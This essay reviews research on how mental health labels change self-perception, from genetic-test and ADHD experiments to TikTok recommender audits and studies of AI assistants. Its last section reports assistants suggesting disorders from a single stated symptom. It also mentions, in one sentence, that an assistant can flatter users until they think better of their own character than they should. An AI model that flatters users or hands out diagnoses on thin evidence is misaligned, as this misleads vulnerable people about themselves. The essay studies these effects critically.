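People without sleep problems may be harder to influence. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) had 54 healthy sleepers keep a diary for a week, then emailed each of them a fictional sleep score, either 92 out of 100 with a smiling face or 22 with an unhappy one. The score made no significant difference to how much their thoughts raced at bedtime, how anxious they were or how they slept over the next week. Differences in method may also explain why this result doesn't match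 the insomnia experiments. Robson and colleagues asked mainly about the nights after the feedback, whereas participants in the insomnia experiments were asked about the same day. A single email may also be easier to dismiss than a device on one's wrist.

*Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (Turnwald et al., 2018) found that what people are told about their genes can affect their bodies. The researchers tested participants for gene variants related to obesity, then told them at random that they had either the high-risk or the protective version. In one experiment, with 116 people, the assigned result concerned capacity for exercise, and it changed how long participants could run, how hard the run felt and how their heart and lungs responded. In the other, with 107 people, it concerned how easily they felt full, and it changed both their reported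 fullness after eating and the physiological signs of it. Some of these effects were larger than those of the actual gene.

This is good evidence that expectation can change a person's state as well as their reports. A runner who expects to do badly may give up sooner, but the body's response to a meal is much harder to fake. However, a gene for feeling full is very different from a psychiatric diagnosis, and participants were tested soon after being told about the gene.

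Matthew Lebowitz and Woo-kyoung Ahn used a similar deception for depression. In one of their studies, with 786 participants, people received a kit with mouthwash and a test strip that changed colour on the tongue, and they believed it was a real genetic test (Yale Scientific, *Know Too Much?*). *Testing Positive for a Genetic Predisposition to Depression Magnifies Retrospective Memory* (Lebowitz and Ahn, 2017) found that news of a genetic predisposition led people to remember more depressive symptoms. *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* (Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom, 2025) reports that even after an educational video, people told they had the predisposition had an average symptom score of 13.91, against 11.09 for the others.

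A test result can't cause symptoms in the weeks before the test. Because participants received their results at random, the difference in reported symptoms must come from what they remembered or were willing to report. The experiment is therefore unusually clear evidence that people reinterpret their past symptoms after receiving a result. This is a problem for diagnosis, because clinicians rely on patients' memories to establish how long a difficulty has lasted.

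The same bias affects how people remember other people's symptoms. Ahn, Bitran and Lebowitz (2020), in *Effects of genetic information on memory for severity of depressive symptoms*, had participants read about a character with mild symptoms of depression and then one with severe symptoms. Those who had read that the first character was genetically predisposed to depression were more likely to misremember that character's symptoms as severe. Worry about oneself can't explain this. The researchers suggest that people treat having a gene for a disorder as nearly the same as having the disorder.

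Such experiments change people's beliefs more consistently than their symptoms. Sandra and colleagues summarise several in which healthy adults learned about conditions that are doubtful or do not exist. People who read that food addiction is real became more likely to think they had it, but showed no symptoms. People who heard about sensitivity to electromagnetic fields often reported symptoms. One possible reason for the difference is that people warned about electromagnetic fields learn which sensations to expect and when, while a label such as ADHD refers to habits that extend over years.

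### Prevalence inflation

In 2023 the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the prevalence inflation hypothesis, which is that mental health awareness campaigns may be contributing to the rise in reported problems. They accept that campaigns help some people recognise a real disorder, but they suggest that others come to interpret milder distress as a disorder. Some of these people then see themselves differently and change their behaviour, for example by avoiding whatever makes them anxious, and this makes their distress worse. The reported rate of disorder goes up, which leads to more campaigns.

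The hypothesis makes two claims, one about overinterpretation and one about a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the evidence for overinterpretation is much better. The ADHD trial and two earlier experiments that Sandra and colleagues describe support it. In one experiment, people who had learned a broad definition of trauma were more likely to count a mildly distressing experience of their own as traumatic. In the other, social media posts that presented anxiety disorder as normal made healthy participants more likely to say they had it. Neither experiment made people more anxious.

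There is some evidence that a label can be self-fulfilling. Warnings about upsetting content tend to increase people's distress while they wait for it, and some mental health programmes in schools have left pupils with lower well-being or more emotional difficulties. But these programmes do much more than provide labels. They may also encourage pupils to dwell on their feelings or take time away from things they enjoy, and comparing schools with and without a programme can't separate these effects from the effect of the labels.

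### Concept creep

Overinterpretation is easier when the concept is broad. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts of harm, including mental illness. A concept can widen horizontally, to include new kinds of experience, or vertically, to include milder versions of experiences it already covered. Someone who calls an unpleasant meeting "trauma" is using a vertically expanded concept.

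In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) tested one way the concept of mental illness might widen without anyone proposing a new definition. They showed 138 German students 240 short statements about a person and asked whether each indicated mental illness. Some were clear cases, such as being unable to tell what is real from what is imagined. Others were ambiguous, such as having few social contacts, or plainly healthy, such as smacking one's lips while eating. For half of the students, clear cases made up a third of the statements throughout, while for the other half they fell to about 4% by the end.

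As clear cases became rarer, students judged more of the remaining statements to be signs of illness. If this also happens outside the laboratory, people who hear a lot about well-being and little about psychosis may come to see more ordinary unhappiness as illness. But the effect was small, and the researchers calculated that a study of this size had only about a 65% chance of detecting it. The study needs repeating with more people before anyone relies heavily on the result.

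*Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey* (Reavley, Jorm and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how widely people apply a diagnosis. It gave each of 6,142 people in Australia aged 16 and over one of five descriptions of a person called Sam, and asked what, if anything, was wrong. When Sam was well but had a family history of depression, 19.8% answered that Sam had depression. This rose to 31.3% when Sam was well but had been depressed before, 47.7% when Sam had some symptoms but too few for a diagnosis, 68.6% when Sam had major depression, and 77.2% when Sam also had suicidal thoughts.

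Many Australians see depression where there is none, while nearly a quarter do not name it in someone who is depressed and suicidal. In the survey, people under 35 were more likely than those over 65 to call milder symptoms depression. This could be because the concept has widened over time, but a single survey can't show that, since the age groups may differ for other reasons.

Reavley and colleagues also asked respondents what they would do in Sam's place. Those who used the label for Sam's milder symptoms were more inclined to see a health professional or take medication. Some of these differences also appeared when Sam was well. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who used the label were no less inclined to help themselves, for instance by exercising. They were slightly more inclined to avoid situations that made them anxious, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

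Respondents who used the label were not more distressed themselves, and the researchers take this to suggest that labelling does not cause distress. The evidence is weak because respondents were labelling Sam. A person can think Sam is depressed without applying the word to their own bad week, and only applying it to themselves could start a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### What a label does to other people's reactions

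A label affects a person partly through how others respond to it. In the first experiment of *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* (Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024), 261 Americans read about people whose problems were on the borderline of depression, bipolar disorder or generalised anxiety. A random half also read that each person had a diagnosis. On five-point scales, the diagnosis raised empathy from 3.15 to 3.43, the belief that the person needed treatment from 3.81 to 4.13, and the belief that the problems would last from 2.74 to 3.11.

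Nearly all of this came from bipolar disorder. The label made no consistent difference for anxiety, and for depression it only increased the perceived need for treatment. Perhaps readers already recognised depression and anxiety from the descriptions, so the label added little. In a second experiment, with 684 people and three other disorders, a label again increased the perceived need for treatment. Altmann and colleagues conclude that labels may also make people seem less able to control their problems or recover from them. If friends and family think this way, they may be kinder to the person and expect less of them.

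People may take a diagnosis less seriously when its name is a very familiar word. *Label matters* (Kulwicka, Rusowicz and Gasiorowska, 2025) described a woman called Alex who was tired, sleeping badly and no longer enjoying her books. Readers put the chance that she had a medical condition at 67 out of 100. This rose to 77 if a doctor had diagnosed "the medical condition", but was only 68 if the doctor had diagnosed depression. The researchers infer that the word "depression" makes a diagnosis seem less legitimate. They got similar results in two larger experiments, though in one of them only for a male character.

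The result of the first experiment has a simpler explanation. Readers who learned that a doctor had found a medical condition could repeat that when asked whether Alex had one, while readers in the depression group had to decide for themselves whether depression counts as a medical condition. A fairer test would have the doctor name a less familiar disorder. If the researchers are right, concept creep harms people with severe depression, because others will take their diagnosis less seriously.

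### What people gain from a diagnosis

The experiments above mostly involved people without the condition, so they can only show what a label does when it is wrong. Patients' accounts are often much more positive. Kaya and colleagues describe interviews with recent recipients of medical care for depression whose doctors had explained its biology to them. These patients felt relieved that their depression was not a personal failing, and they blamed themselves less. In another set of interviews, patients who had taken part in genetic research said their families had become more accepting and it was easier to ask for help.

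Such accounts show that a diagnosis and an explanation can bring relief, although people who agree to an interview about their illness may be more comfortable with it than most. Relief also doesn't show that the explanation is right. In another study in the same review, researchers offered people their test results for a variant of a gene that helps transport serotonin. About two thirds wanted to know, and of those who found out, 92% were pleased and none regretted it. Scientists have since questioned whether this variant makes people more vulnerable to depression.

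The same explanation can also discourage people. Kaya and colleagues report that people with symptoms of depression who attributed them to their genes expected the depression to last longer and thought recovery less likely. After watching a short video about how the effects of genes can change, such people became more hopeful and more confident that they could manage their moods, and some of the improvement remained six weeks later. So a person may benefit from a label but be harmed by the idea that the condition is permanent, and an explanation can correct that idea without taking away the label's benefits.

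Self-labelling has similarly mixed effects. People with broader concepts of mental disorder are more likely to diagnose themselves, and people who diagnose themselves are more likely to have sought professional help recently, which is a benefit if they need it. But Altmann and colleagues cite a study of American college students in which those who called themselves depressed felt less control over their symptoms than others with equally severe symptoms. The label may have made them feel helpless, or people who already felt helpless may have been more likely to use it.

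The gains are probably largest for people whose condition has gone unrecognised for years. Sandra and colleagues chose ADHD partly because doctors overdiagnose and underdiagnose it, and tend to miss it in women and adults. For the people they miss, self-diagnosis may be the only way to reach an assessment, since nobody else has suggested one. A campaign that reduced all self-diagnosis would leave these people worse off.

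### When a label helps and when it harms

A label is most likely to help when it is accurate and leads to something useful, such as effective treatment or extra time in an exam. It can also help a person who has blamed themselves for a difficulty they didn't choose. It is most likely to harm when it is wrong and the person acts on it, for example by taking medication they don't need or giving up things they could have done. Even an accurate label can do harm if the person concludes that they can't improve.

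Whether information about a condition is worth spreading depends on more than its accuracy. Suppose that 3 of every 100 students at an ADHD workshop have the condition without knowing it, and that all three recognise themselves. If the other 97 respond as the participants in Toronto did, the workshop will cause about 22 of them to be undecided or think they have ADHD a week later, or about seven for every student who correctly recognises the condition.

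The benefit could still outweigh the harm. If most of the 22 soon forget about it, or a short assessment corrects them, they lose little, while the other three may gain a treatment that changes their lives. The harm would be greater if many of the 22 organised their studies and friendships around a condition they do not have. Sandra and colleagues could not find out which outcome is more common, because after a week they told participants the study's real purpose to remove any false belief it had given them.

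## Recommenders that classify without saying so

In the Toronto trial, a presenter described ADHD to people and asked whether the symptoms applied to them. A recommender does neither. It may group someone with other people who watch a lot of ADHD videos, but that person sees only the next video, not the grouping.

A recommender can change how users see themselves without telling them how it has classified them, either through inference or through exposure. A user who notices that their feed keeps offering videos about ADHD may infer that something about them prompted the recommendations, and so apply the label to themselves. Exposure can affect even users who never wonder why the videos are there. After seeing hundreds of them, they may pick up the vocabulary, come to think that ADHD is very common and begin to count lost keys as a symptom.

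Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds*, an essay that applies Hacking's ideas to AI, calls this kind of classification covert. It compares recommenders to people who treat someone as an expert, which leads that person to act like one without being called an expert. In Prospect Journal's *Just What the Doctor Didn't Order*, Caroline Petronis, a doctoral student in sociology, describes a possible effect of exposure. Some adolescent girls developed tics that had no known neurological cause and resembled those of an influencer whose videos they had watched. They seem to have picked up movements rather than a belief about themselves. But there were few of them, and girls already prone to tics may have been more likely to watch such videos.

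### Advertisements as implied labels

Researchers can test for inference by showing everyone the same thing and varying only the explanation. Summers, Smith and Reczek did this with online ads in *An Audience of One* (2016). In one of their experiments, 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then saw an ad for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics" (Ohio State University, *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, 2016). The researchers told some students that the ad was based on their browsing, and others that it was based on characteristics such as their age and gender. They gave the rest no explanation.

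Students who believed their browsing had triggered the ad were more likely to say it suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food, and more likely to say they would buy a discount voucher for the restaurant. Students who thought the ad was based on their age and gender were no keener on the voucher than those who got no explanation. Everyone saw the same ad, so the difference must come from what the students believed about why they were seeing it.

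Summers and colleagues call an ad that appears to be based on someone's online behaviour an implied social label. In one of their experiments, people who received such an ad for an environmentally friendly product saw themselves as greener and were more likely to donate to an environmental cause. Stated labels can have a similar effect. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* cites a classic study in which people who had given to charity were more likely to give again if someone called them charitable.

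An implied label changes how people see themselves only if they find it plausible. Ads for outdoor products did not change how people with no interest in the outdoors saw themselves. That rules out many labels, but probably not ADHD, because many ADHD videos show everyday lapses that could seem to fit almost anyone.

The experiments leave open whether users of a feed would work out the targeting on their own, because the researchers told participants about it. Working it out may not be hard on TikTok, which calls its main feed "For You". The restaurant experiment also can't measure the effect of seeing the ad, because every student saw it. To measure that effect, researchers would instead have to vary what people see and keep their beliefs about why they see it the same.

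### Thirty accounts on TikTok

Researchers audit a recommender by running their own accounts and recording what each one receives. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) set up 30 new TikTok accounts, ran them with software from 1 to 7 January 2026, and collected 8,727 videos.

On the first day, half of the accounts searched for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half searched for support, such as "depression help". Each account watched 14 of the search results for 10 to 15 seconds each and did not search again. It then scrolled through 40 videos a day in the main feed. A language model classified each video as about mental health or not, using its captions, on-screen text and images.

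A third of the accounts then watched mental health videos for about 32 seconds and skipped everything else after about 7. Another third did the opposite. The rest watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds. None liked a video or followed anyone, so their main signal was how long they watched. The table shows the share of videos the model classed as being about mental health, including the search results from the first day.

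| What the account did | Searched in distress | Searched for help |
|---|---|---|
| Lingered on mental health videos | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| Watched all videos equally briefly | 20.2% | 16.3% |
| Skipped mental health videos | 12.6% | 10.9% |

All the accounts started with a similar share of mental health videos on the first day. By the second day, the share had fallen sharply for accounts that skipped these videos or watched everything briefly, while it kept rising for several days for accounts that lingered on them. An account's searches made little difference to the amount of mental health content but affected the kind. Among the accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those whose searches had expressed distress received more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones.

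The 45% is more reliable than the lower figures. The researchers had told the model to include doubtful cases, and when a person checked 100 videos, only 63% of those the model had flagged were about mental health. Since the model flagged about a quarter of all videos, it must have wrongly flagged roughly a tenth of those that weren't about mental health. If this error rate was the same for every account, the true share would be about 40% for accounts that lingered and at most a few per cent for those that skipped. This rough correction makes the contrast between the accounts larger.

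It also weakens the audit's conclusion that a single search leaves a lasting footprint. Jamie and colleagues base this on the fact that mental health videos never disappeared completely, even from accounts that skipped them. But the remaining videos could be the model's mistakes, or TikTok might show everybody that many. Every account in the audit began with a search about mental health, so the audit has no ordinary new account for comparison.

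The audit's figures for harm are also hard to interpret. Videos encouraging self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", which dismisses real distress with good cheer, were among the most common potentially harmful ones. For accounts that lingered, the paper reports that 22.5% of all the videos they watched were potentially harmful, but 42.4% of those from the feed were. Nearly everything they watched came from the feed, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

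### What real viewing histories add

Few people would linger on every video about mental health and skip all the others, so 45% is close to a worst case for one week. Data from real users are less extreme. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* carries a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos from the viewing histories of nearly 900 Americans. For Amy Russell, a 35-year-old who complained that she couldn't get ADHD videos off her feed, about one video in 11 was about mental health.

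The Post compared how many videos on a topic appeared among the 50 a user received before watching or skipping one and among the 50 after. Undoing the effect of watching one video almost to the end took an average of 2.2 skips for mental health, compared with 1.3 for cats or politics. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how its system works. The comparison can also mislead because people's interests change. Someone who watches a whole video about ADHD may search for the term that same evening, which would also add ADHD videos to the next 50.

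Still, the analysis suggests that an interest in mental health affects a feed more persistently than most interests do. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post, suggested this might be because people want to engage with the topic only some of the time. If so, the recommender keeps showing the videos on days when the user would prefer something else. TikTok has a "Not Interested" button, but *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) found that the interface makes it hard to find.

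### An account that never searched

Every account in the audit by Jamie and colleagues had shown an interest in mental health before the feed recommended content about it. Petronis tested what happens without that first step, in a study published in *Social Science & Medicine* in 2026. *How "Dr. TikTok" Suggests a Diagnosis* (Aiken, 2026) reports that Petronis used a new TikTok account for two months without ever searching for ADHD or autism. In that time the account received 467 videos about ADHD, autism and "neurodivergence".

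This is good evidence that a feed can raise the possibility of a diagnosis with someone who hasn't asked about one, but weaker evidence of how often that happens. The total comes to about eight videos a day, which is 20% of the videos for someone who watches 40 a day but only 2% for someone who watches 400. The study also used only one account, whose owner was interested in the topic. Petronis had told Prospect Journal before the study, "Once you watch one, you know, you get more". Stopping to look at a video for research also counts as watching it.

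Petronis analysed the 100 videos with the most engagement, which had over 40 million views in total. Many addressed the viewer as "you" or acted out a scene from the viewer's point of view. Some linked ADHD or autism to habits such as arranging pillows or preferring small spoons, and many treated self-diagnosis as being as valid as a clinical assessment. So the videos a recommender selects often contain an explicit classification, even though the recommender never shows its own. According to Aiken, the format made viewers feel personally diagnosed. That is a reasonable guess from the videos, but Petronis did not study the people who watched them.

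Petronis describes watching such a video as "passive consent" to more of them and even to a suggested diagnosis. The term is misleading because someone who watches out of curiosity has not agreed to anything. Petronis more usefully contrasts this with visiting a doctor or searching Google, where people at least ask for a category before they get one.

### How accurate the videos are

Many of these videos are inaccurate, which makes it harder for viewers to see that a description does not fit them. A feed that shows the videos to the wrong people therefore does more damage. *Quality, reliability and misinformation in mental health and neurodivergence content* (Carter, Gracey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of 5,057 social media posts. The share of posts with misinformation ranged from 0% to 56.9%, and it was higher on TikTok than on YouTube. In a University of East Anglia statement,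 Carter said that studies had found 52% of ADHD videos and 41% of autism videos on TikTok to be inaccurate.

These percentages depend heavily on the topic and on who made the videos. The Star's *ADHD and autism 'misrepresented' on social media, study finds* reports that the lowest figure, 0%, was for videos about anxiety and depression on YouTube Kids, and the highest, 56.9%, was for YouTube videos about claustrophobia. For ADHD on TikTok, the University of East Anglia gives 3% for videos by professionals and 55% for the rest. The studies also defined misinformation in different ways, which is one reason the reviewers did not combine them into a single estimate. TikTok called the review flawed and said it relied on outdated research.

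*A double-edged hashtag* (Karasavva, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of British Columbia, covers 98 of the 100 most viewed TikTok videos tagged #ADHD on one day in January 2023. Two clinical psychologists compared each claim about symptoms with the official diagnostic criteria. At least one of them accepted 48.7% of the claims as describing a real symptom of ADHD. Of the remaining claims, 68.5% better described normal human experience, in the judgment of at least one psychologist.

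Some of the failed claims may still have been true. "My ADHD makes me do this" can be an honest account of one person's life without describing a symptom in the manual. The bigger problem is that viewers rarely learn how far such an account applies to them. Only 1.4% of the videos mentioned that people without ADHD might have the same experience. Half of the creators were selling something or asking for money, which gave many of them a financial reason to make videos that a lot of people would recognise themselves in.

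Accuracy also does little to make a video popular. *Portrayals of Depression on TikTok* (Rainer and Beyens, 2026) scored 210 videos from 0 to 4 by how well they matched the diagnostic criteria for depression. The average was 1.21, and medical professionals did not score significantly higher than anyone else. Scores were low partly because short videos can't cover much, so a video could describe one symptom correctly and still score low for leaving out the others. Videos with higher scores did not get more likes, comments, saves and shares, but videos with personal stories, emotional appeals or music did. A recommender that ranks videos by predicted engagement would therefore tend to favour these features over accuracy.

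This could change the category as well as the viewers. The psychiatrist Anthony Yeung told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there are now "two visions of what ADHD is", one on social media and one among patients. In the study by Karasavva and colleagues, most of the creators who listed credentials cited their own experience of ADHD. If the label has changed these creators and they are now changing the popular idea of the condition, that would complete Hacking's loop. The recommender would be part of the loop because it influences whose descriptions spread.

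### What ten videos did to viewers

An audit can't show that a feed changes how people see themselves, because the audit's accounts have no beliefs about themselves. Karasavva and colleagues did measure beliefs, in a second study with 843 students aged 18 to 25. Of these, 198 had a formal diagnosis of ADHD, 421 had diagnosed themselves and 224 did not think they had it. The researchers deliberately recruited extra people from the first two groups. All the students watched the five TikTok videos that the psychologists had rated highest and the five they had rated lowest.

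Before and after watching the videos, students rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they had ADHD or, in the group without it, that they did not. The main analysis covers the 418 students who then chose to watch one of the psychologists discuss the videos. Among them, students without ADHD became less confident that they didn't have it, dropping from 5.15 to 4.77 after the TikTok videos, then rising to 5.06 after the psychologist's explanation. Students who had diagnosed themselves became slightly more confident, from 4.49 to 4.60, and the psychologist did not change their minds.

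This fits the idea that ADHD videos make people more open to the label, but the study had no comparison group watching other videos. Among the 843 students, those with a formal diagnosis also became slightly less confident, from 5.99 to 5.82, so some of the drop among students without ADHD may come from answering the same question twice. The Toronto trial is stronger evidence because it had a control group, though its participants weren't using a feed.

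Beliefs about ADHD can also change without any video. The researchers excluded another 211 students who had indicated when they signed up that they had or might have ADHD, but said in the study that they did not think they had it. These students made up about a quarter of those who had said yes at first. One likely reason is that people more readily agree that they "may have" a condition than say that they have it.

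Students on average guessed that 34% of the population could be diagnosed with ADHD, while the researchers put the true figure for adults at 3 to 7%. Students who watched more ADHD content on TikTok gave higher estimates, even after the researchers controlled for whether they had ADHD themselves. Seeing a condition every day probably makes people think it is common, but people who already think ADHD is common may also watch more videos about it. The results therefore don't establish the causal claim in the title of UBC Psychology's *ADHD misinformation on TikTok is shaping young adults' perceptions*.

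### What users say about their feeds

Users can tell researchers what they think a feed reveals about them, which audits and confidence ratings can't show. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), Milton, Runningen and colleagues held workshops with 21 people who had diagnosed or self-reported depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. The participants had theories about what changed their feeds, but they often couldn't connect what they did on a platform with what they saw next and how it made them feel, a problem the researchers call entanglement.

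A user's theory can affect them even if it is wrong, as the restaurant experiment suggests. Someone who believes that TikTok has detected their autism could conclude that they are autistic whether or not the belief is true. The viewing habits of similar users are some evidence about what a person will watch, but much weaker evidence about what condition they have. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendations can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are, but that users who can't see the reasons for a recommendation may draw the wrong conclusions.

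People seem willing to see themselves in such records. *Algorithmic Mirror* (2025) describes a tool that shows users what software can infer from their viewing history, and 9 of the 14 people who tried it found the results accurate. One compared their YouTube and Spotify records and concluded that "different personalities exist within each platform". Meryl Alper, a researcher at Northeastern University, uses the term "platformed diagnosis" for when people consider whether they have ADHD or autism after an algorithm has suggested the idea. In Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok helping autistic people self-diagnose?*, Alper points out that they often do this together, in the comments under a video.

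Users' accounts also show the outcome can be good. Russell told The Philadelphia Inquirer that ADHD videos first made her wonder whether her forgetfulness was a symptom rather than a flaw. After two years of watching them she went to a doctor, who diagnosed ADHD, and she says medication and new habits have changed her life for the better. But Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive compulsive disorder, had to stop using TikTok for a while because videos about her symptoms were making them worse. Neither can know what would have happened without the feed, and journalists are more likely to hear from people with a striking story. These accounts are most useful for suggesting what to measure in a larger group.

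### Whether feeds only follow an interest

Sceptics can object that recommenders merely give people more of what already interests them, and some of the evidence fits this. Students with a formal ADHD diagnosis reported watching the most ADHD content, followed by those who had diagnosed themselves and then those without ADHD. Russell presumably had ADHD long before TikTok showed her a video about it. Even the audit fits, since the accounts that received the most mental health content were the ones whose activity suggested interest in it.

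But a feed that follows an interest can also strengthen it. In the audit, accounts that made the same searches ended up with very different feeds because some watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer. A person's curiosity might fade by the next day if the feed did not keep supplying videos. Researchers would have to vary the feeds of people who start with the same level of interest to find out whether a feed like this also changes what they believe about themselves, which none of the studies above did.

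People also watch videos about a condition for reasons other than thinking they have it. Ace Bannon, a 19-year-old in Utah, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he started watching videos about autism because many of his best friends were autistic. TikTok soon showed him one autistic adult after another talking about childhood trauma, and he wanted his old feed back. His viewing record would look much the same whether he wanted to understand his friends or was wondering about himself.

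## Assistants that tell users what they are like

Ace Bannon could have told an assistant in one sentence that his interest in autism was about his friends. But a conversation with an assistant can also change how users see themselves, in at least three ways. The assistant can name a condition, as it did for the student who couldn't concentrate. Users may start to describe their own personalities as more like the assistant's, even if the conversation never touches on personality. And an assistant can flatter users until they think better of their character or conduct than they should. The last two influences often involve no stated label. Studies of naming have mostly examined what assistants write, while studies of the other two have measured changes in people.

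### How often assistants name a condition

Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, tested how language models respond when someone mentions a single symptom. They took 42 symptoms from standard depression and anxiety questionnaires and described each at four levels, from absent to severe. For insomnia, the descriptions ranged from "I've been sleeping well" to lying awake for a long time in the middle of the night. They sent eight models five wordings of each description, 840 prompts in all.

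Most of the study is about whether the models referred people to professional help. To count diagnoses, a team member with training in psychology read all eight models' responses to 42 of the prompts, or 336 responses. A response counted as an attempted diagnosis if it directly suggested that the user might have a clinical condition, such as an anxiety disorder. Telling users that they might feel depressed did not count, because people often use "depressed" to describe a mood. Attempted diagnoses appeared in 23.5% of the responses.

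The rate ranged from 7.1% (3 of 42 responses) for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 45.2% (19 of 42) for Google's Gemma 3 12B, a gap too large to put down to chance. Length may explain part of it. Claude's responses were the shortest, averaging 145 words, and Gemma's the longest, averaging 808, so Gemma had more room to list possible explanations. Gemma answered the prompt "When I wake up I feel sad" with possible causes that included depression, anxiety, seasonal affective disorder and bipolar disorder. Such a list is less definite than "this sounds like depression", but it still introduces four disorders in response to a seven-word prompt.

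Benson and colleagues report the diagnosis rate for each model but not for each level of severity. The 42 prompts covered the four levels evenly, so about a quarter of them included no symptom. If none of those prompts led to a diagnosis, the rate for the others would be about 31%. Referrals, which the researchers did break down by severity, rose sharply in every model between no symptom and a mild one, but changed less consistently after that. If diagnoses follow the same pattern, a person with a mild symptom may be nearly as likely to receive one as a person with a severe symptom.

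The 23.5% figure is rough. Only one person judged the responses, so we don't know whether another reader would have agreed. The paper defines a diagnosis as a mental health condition, but the annotator's instructions also mentioned medical conditions, so a response that attributed a pounding heart to a thyroid problem might have counted as a diagnosis. Most of the models were small, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. The prompts also didn't ask for a diagnosis. The student in the earlier example did, and people who ask for one probably get one more often.

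Mental health first aid teaches ordinary people to support someone in distress but not to attempt a diagnosis. The researchers suggest its guidelines as a starting point for assistants. A strict ban on suggesting diagnoses would disadvantage people whose condition has gone unrecognised. But one sentence about a symptom is too little evidence for anyone to suggest a disorder.

Since the study had no human users, it can't show whether people believe these diagnoses. The Toronto trial is the closest evidence, but its participants applied the label to themselves. Researchers could test this better by randomly varying whether an assistant names a condition, then asking users a week later what they believe about themselves.

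### Grief, stress and the advice people get

An assistant can imply that something is wrong by recommending treatment, even if it doesn't name a condition. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models for advice on 19 invented cases and collected 35,055 answers. Seventeen cases described a disorder. The other two described a person grieving normally three weeks after the death of a spouse, and a person under stress that fell short of any disorder.

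When asked simply what they would recommend, the models named an average of 1.6 interventions for the stressed person and 5.0 for the bereaved one, compared with 11.8 across all the cases. These counts include helplines, books and support organisations as well as treatments. In a separate test, 29 of the models rated possible treatments from −3 to +3. For stress, doing nothing was rated highest or tied for highest in 93% of the ratings.

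The models recommended help more readily for grief. They suggested supportive psychotherapy in 54% of responses and rated it +2.8, above the +1.8 they gave to no therapy. Some responses also mentioned therapy for complicated grief, which is grief that stays intense for unusually long, but 211 of those 246 either recommended it only if the grief persisted or said it wasn't needed yet.

These results are evidence against the idea that assistants treat all unhappiness as illness. But they are about recommendations rather than diagnoses, and the cases were clear summaries, whereas a real user might describe sleeplessness and crying without mentioning that their spouse has just died.

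The audit also suggests that naming a disorder can change the advice a person receives. The researchers wrote each case in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient. For binge-eating disorder, the models' answers mentioned lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for it, without being asked about it in 92% of answers to clinicians but 18% of answers to patients. The models may give patients more cautious answers. But the clinician versions always named the disorder, while only 7 of the 17 patient versions did, so Flathers and colleagues can't separate the effect of who was asking from the effect of naming the disorder. If naming it matters, people who have diagnosed themselves will get different advice from people who only describe the same symptoms.

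### Gender and ADHD

Assistants learn from what people have written, so they could repeat clinicians' tendency to miss ADHD in women. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, looked for this bias in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They turned first-person descriptions of ADHD symptoms from Reddit into 430 short sentences and had the model match each one to "women", "men" or "basketball", which was included to catch meaningless answers. In another version, the model chose between first names such as Kristin and Shawn. The researchers compared its choices with the proportions of women and men in a sample of 2,257 adults with ADHD.

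When the options were "women" and "men", GPT-4o generally linked the symptoms to women more often than the clinical figures would predict. With first names instead, its choices ranged from nearly even to close to those figures. The researchers suggest that measures meant to reduce bias may overcorrect when a prompt mentions gender explicitly.

GPT-4o had to guess a person's gender from a symptom, so the study did not test self-diagnosis, despite the paper's title. A user seeking a diagnosis wants the model to infer a condition. The model could link ADHD symptoms to women and still suggest ADHD equally often to women and men. A direct test would send it the same message under different names and count how often the reply suggests ADHD.

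### Becoming more like the assistant

According to earlier research, people tend to describe themselves more similarly after talking to each other. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also happens when people talk to a chatbot. The study recruited 110 adults in the United States, of whom 92 completed it. Their average age was 39.

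Participants first rated how well each of 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%. Twelve traits were pleasant, such as "cheerful" and "loyal", and eight were unpleasant, such as "jealous" and "stingy". Half of the participants, chosen at random, then chatted with GPT-4o about personal topics, such as their most treasured memory. The other half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. Conversations had to last 5 to 15 minutes and at least 10 turns, and the average was 9 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated themselves on the 20 traits again.

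To measure the chatbot's personality, the researchers had GPT-4o rate itself on the 20 traits 100 times and averaged the results. They then calculated how far each participant was from GPT-4o by adding up the differences on all the traits:

distance = |s₁ − a₁| + |s₂ − a₂| + … + |s₂₀ − a₂₀|

Here, s is the participant's rating of a trait and a is GPT-4o's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, participants' average rating for "enthusiastic" was 0.61 before the conversation and GPT-4o's was 0.80, a difference of 0.19. Afterwards the participants' average rose to 0.66, reducing the difference to 0.14. If a person's total distance is smaller after the conversation, their self-description has moved toward GPT-4o's.

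| Topics | Distance before | Distance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 4.19 | 3.83 | −0.36 |
| Impersonal | 4.55 | 4.38 | −0.16 |

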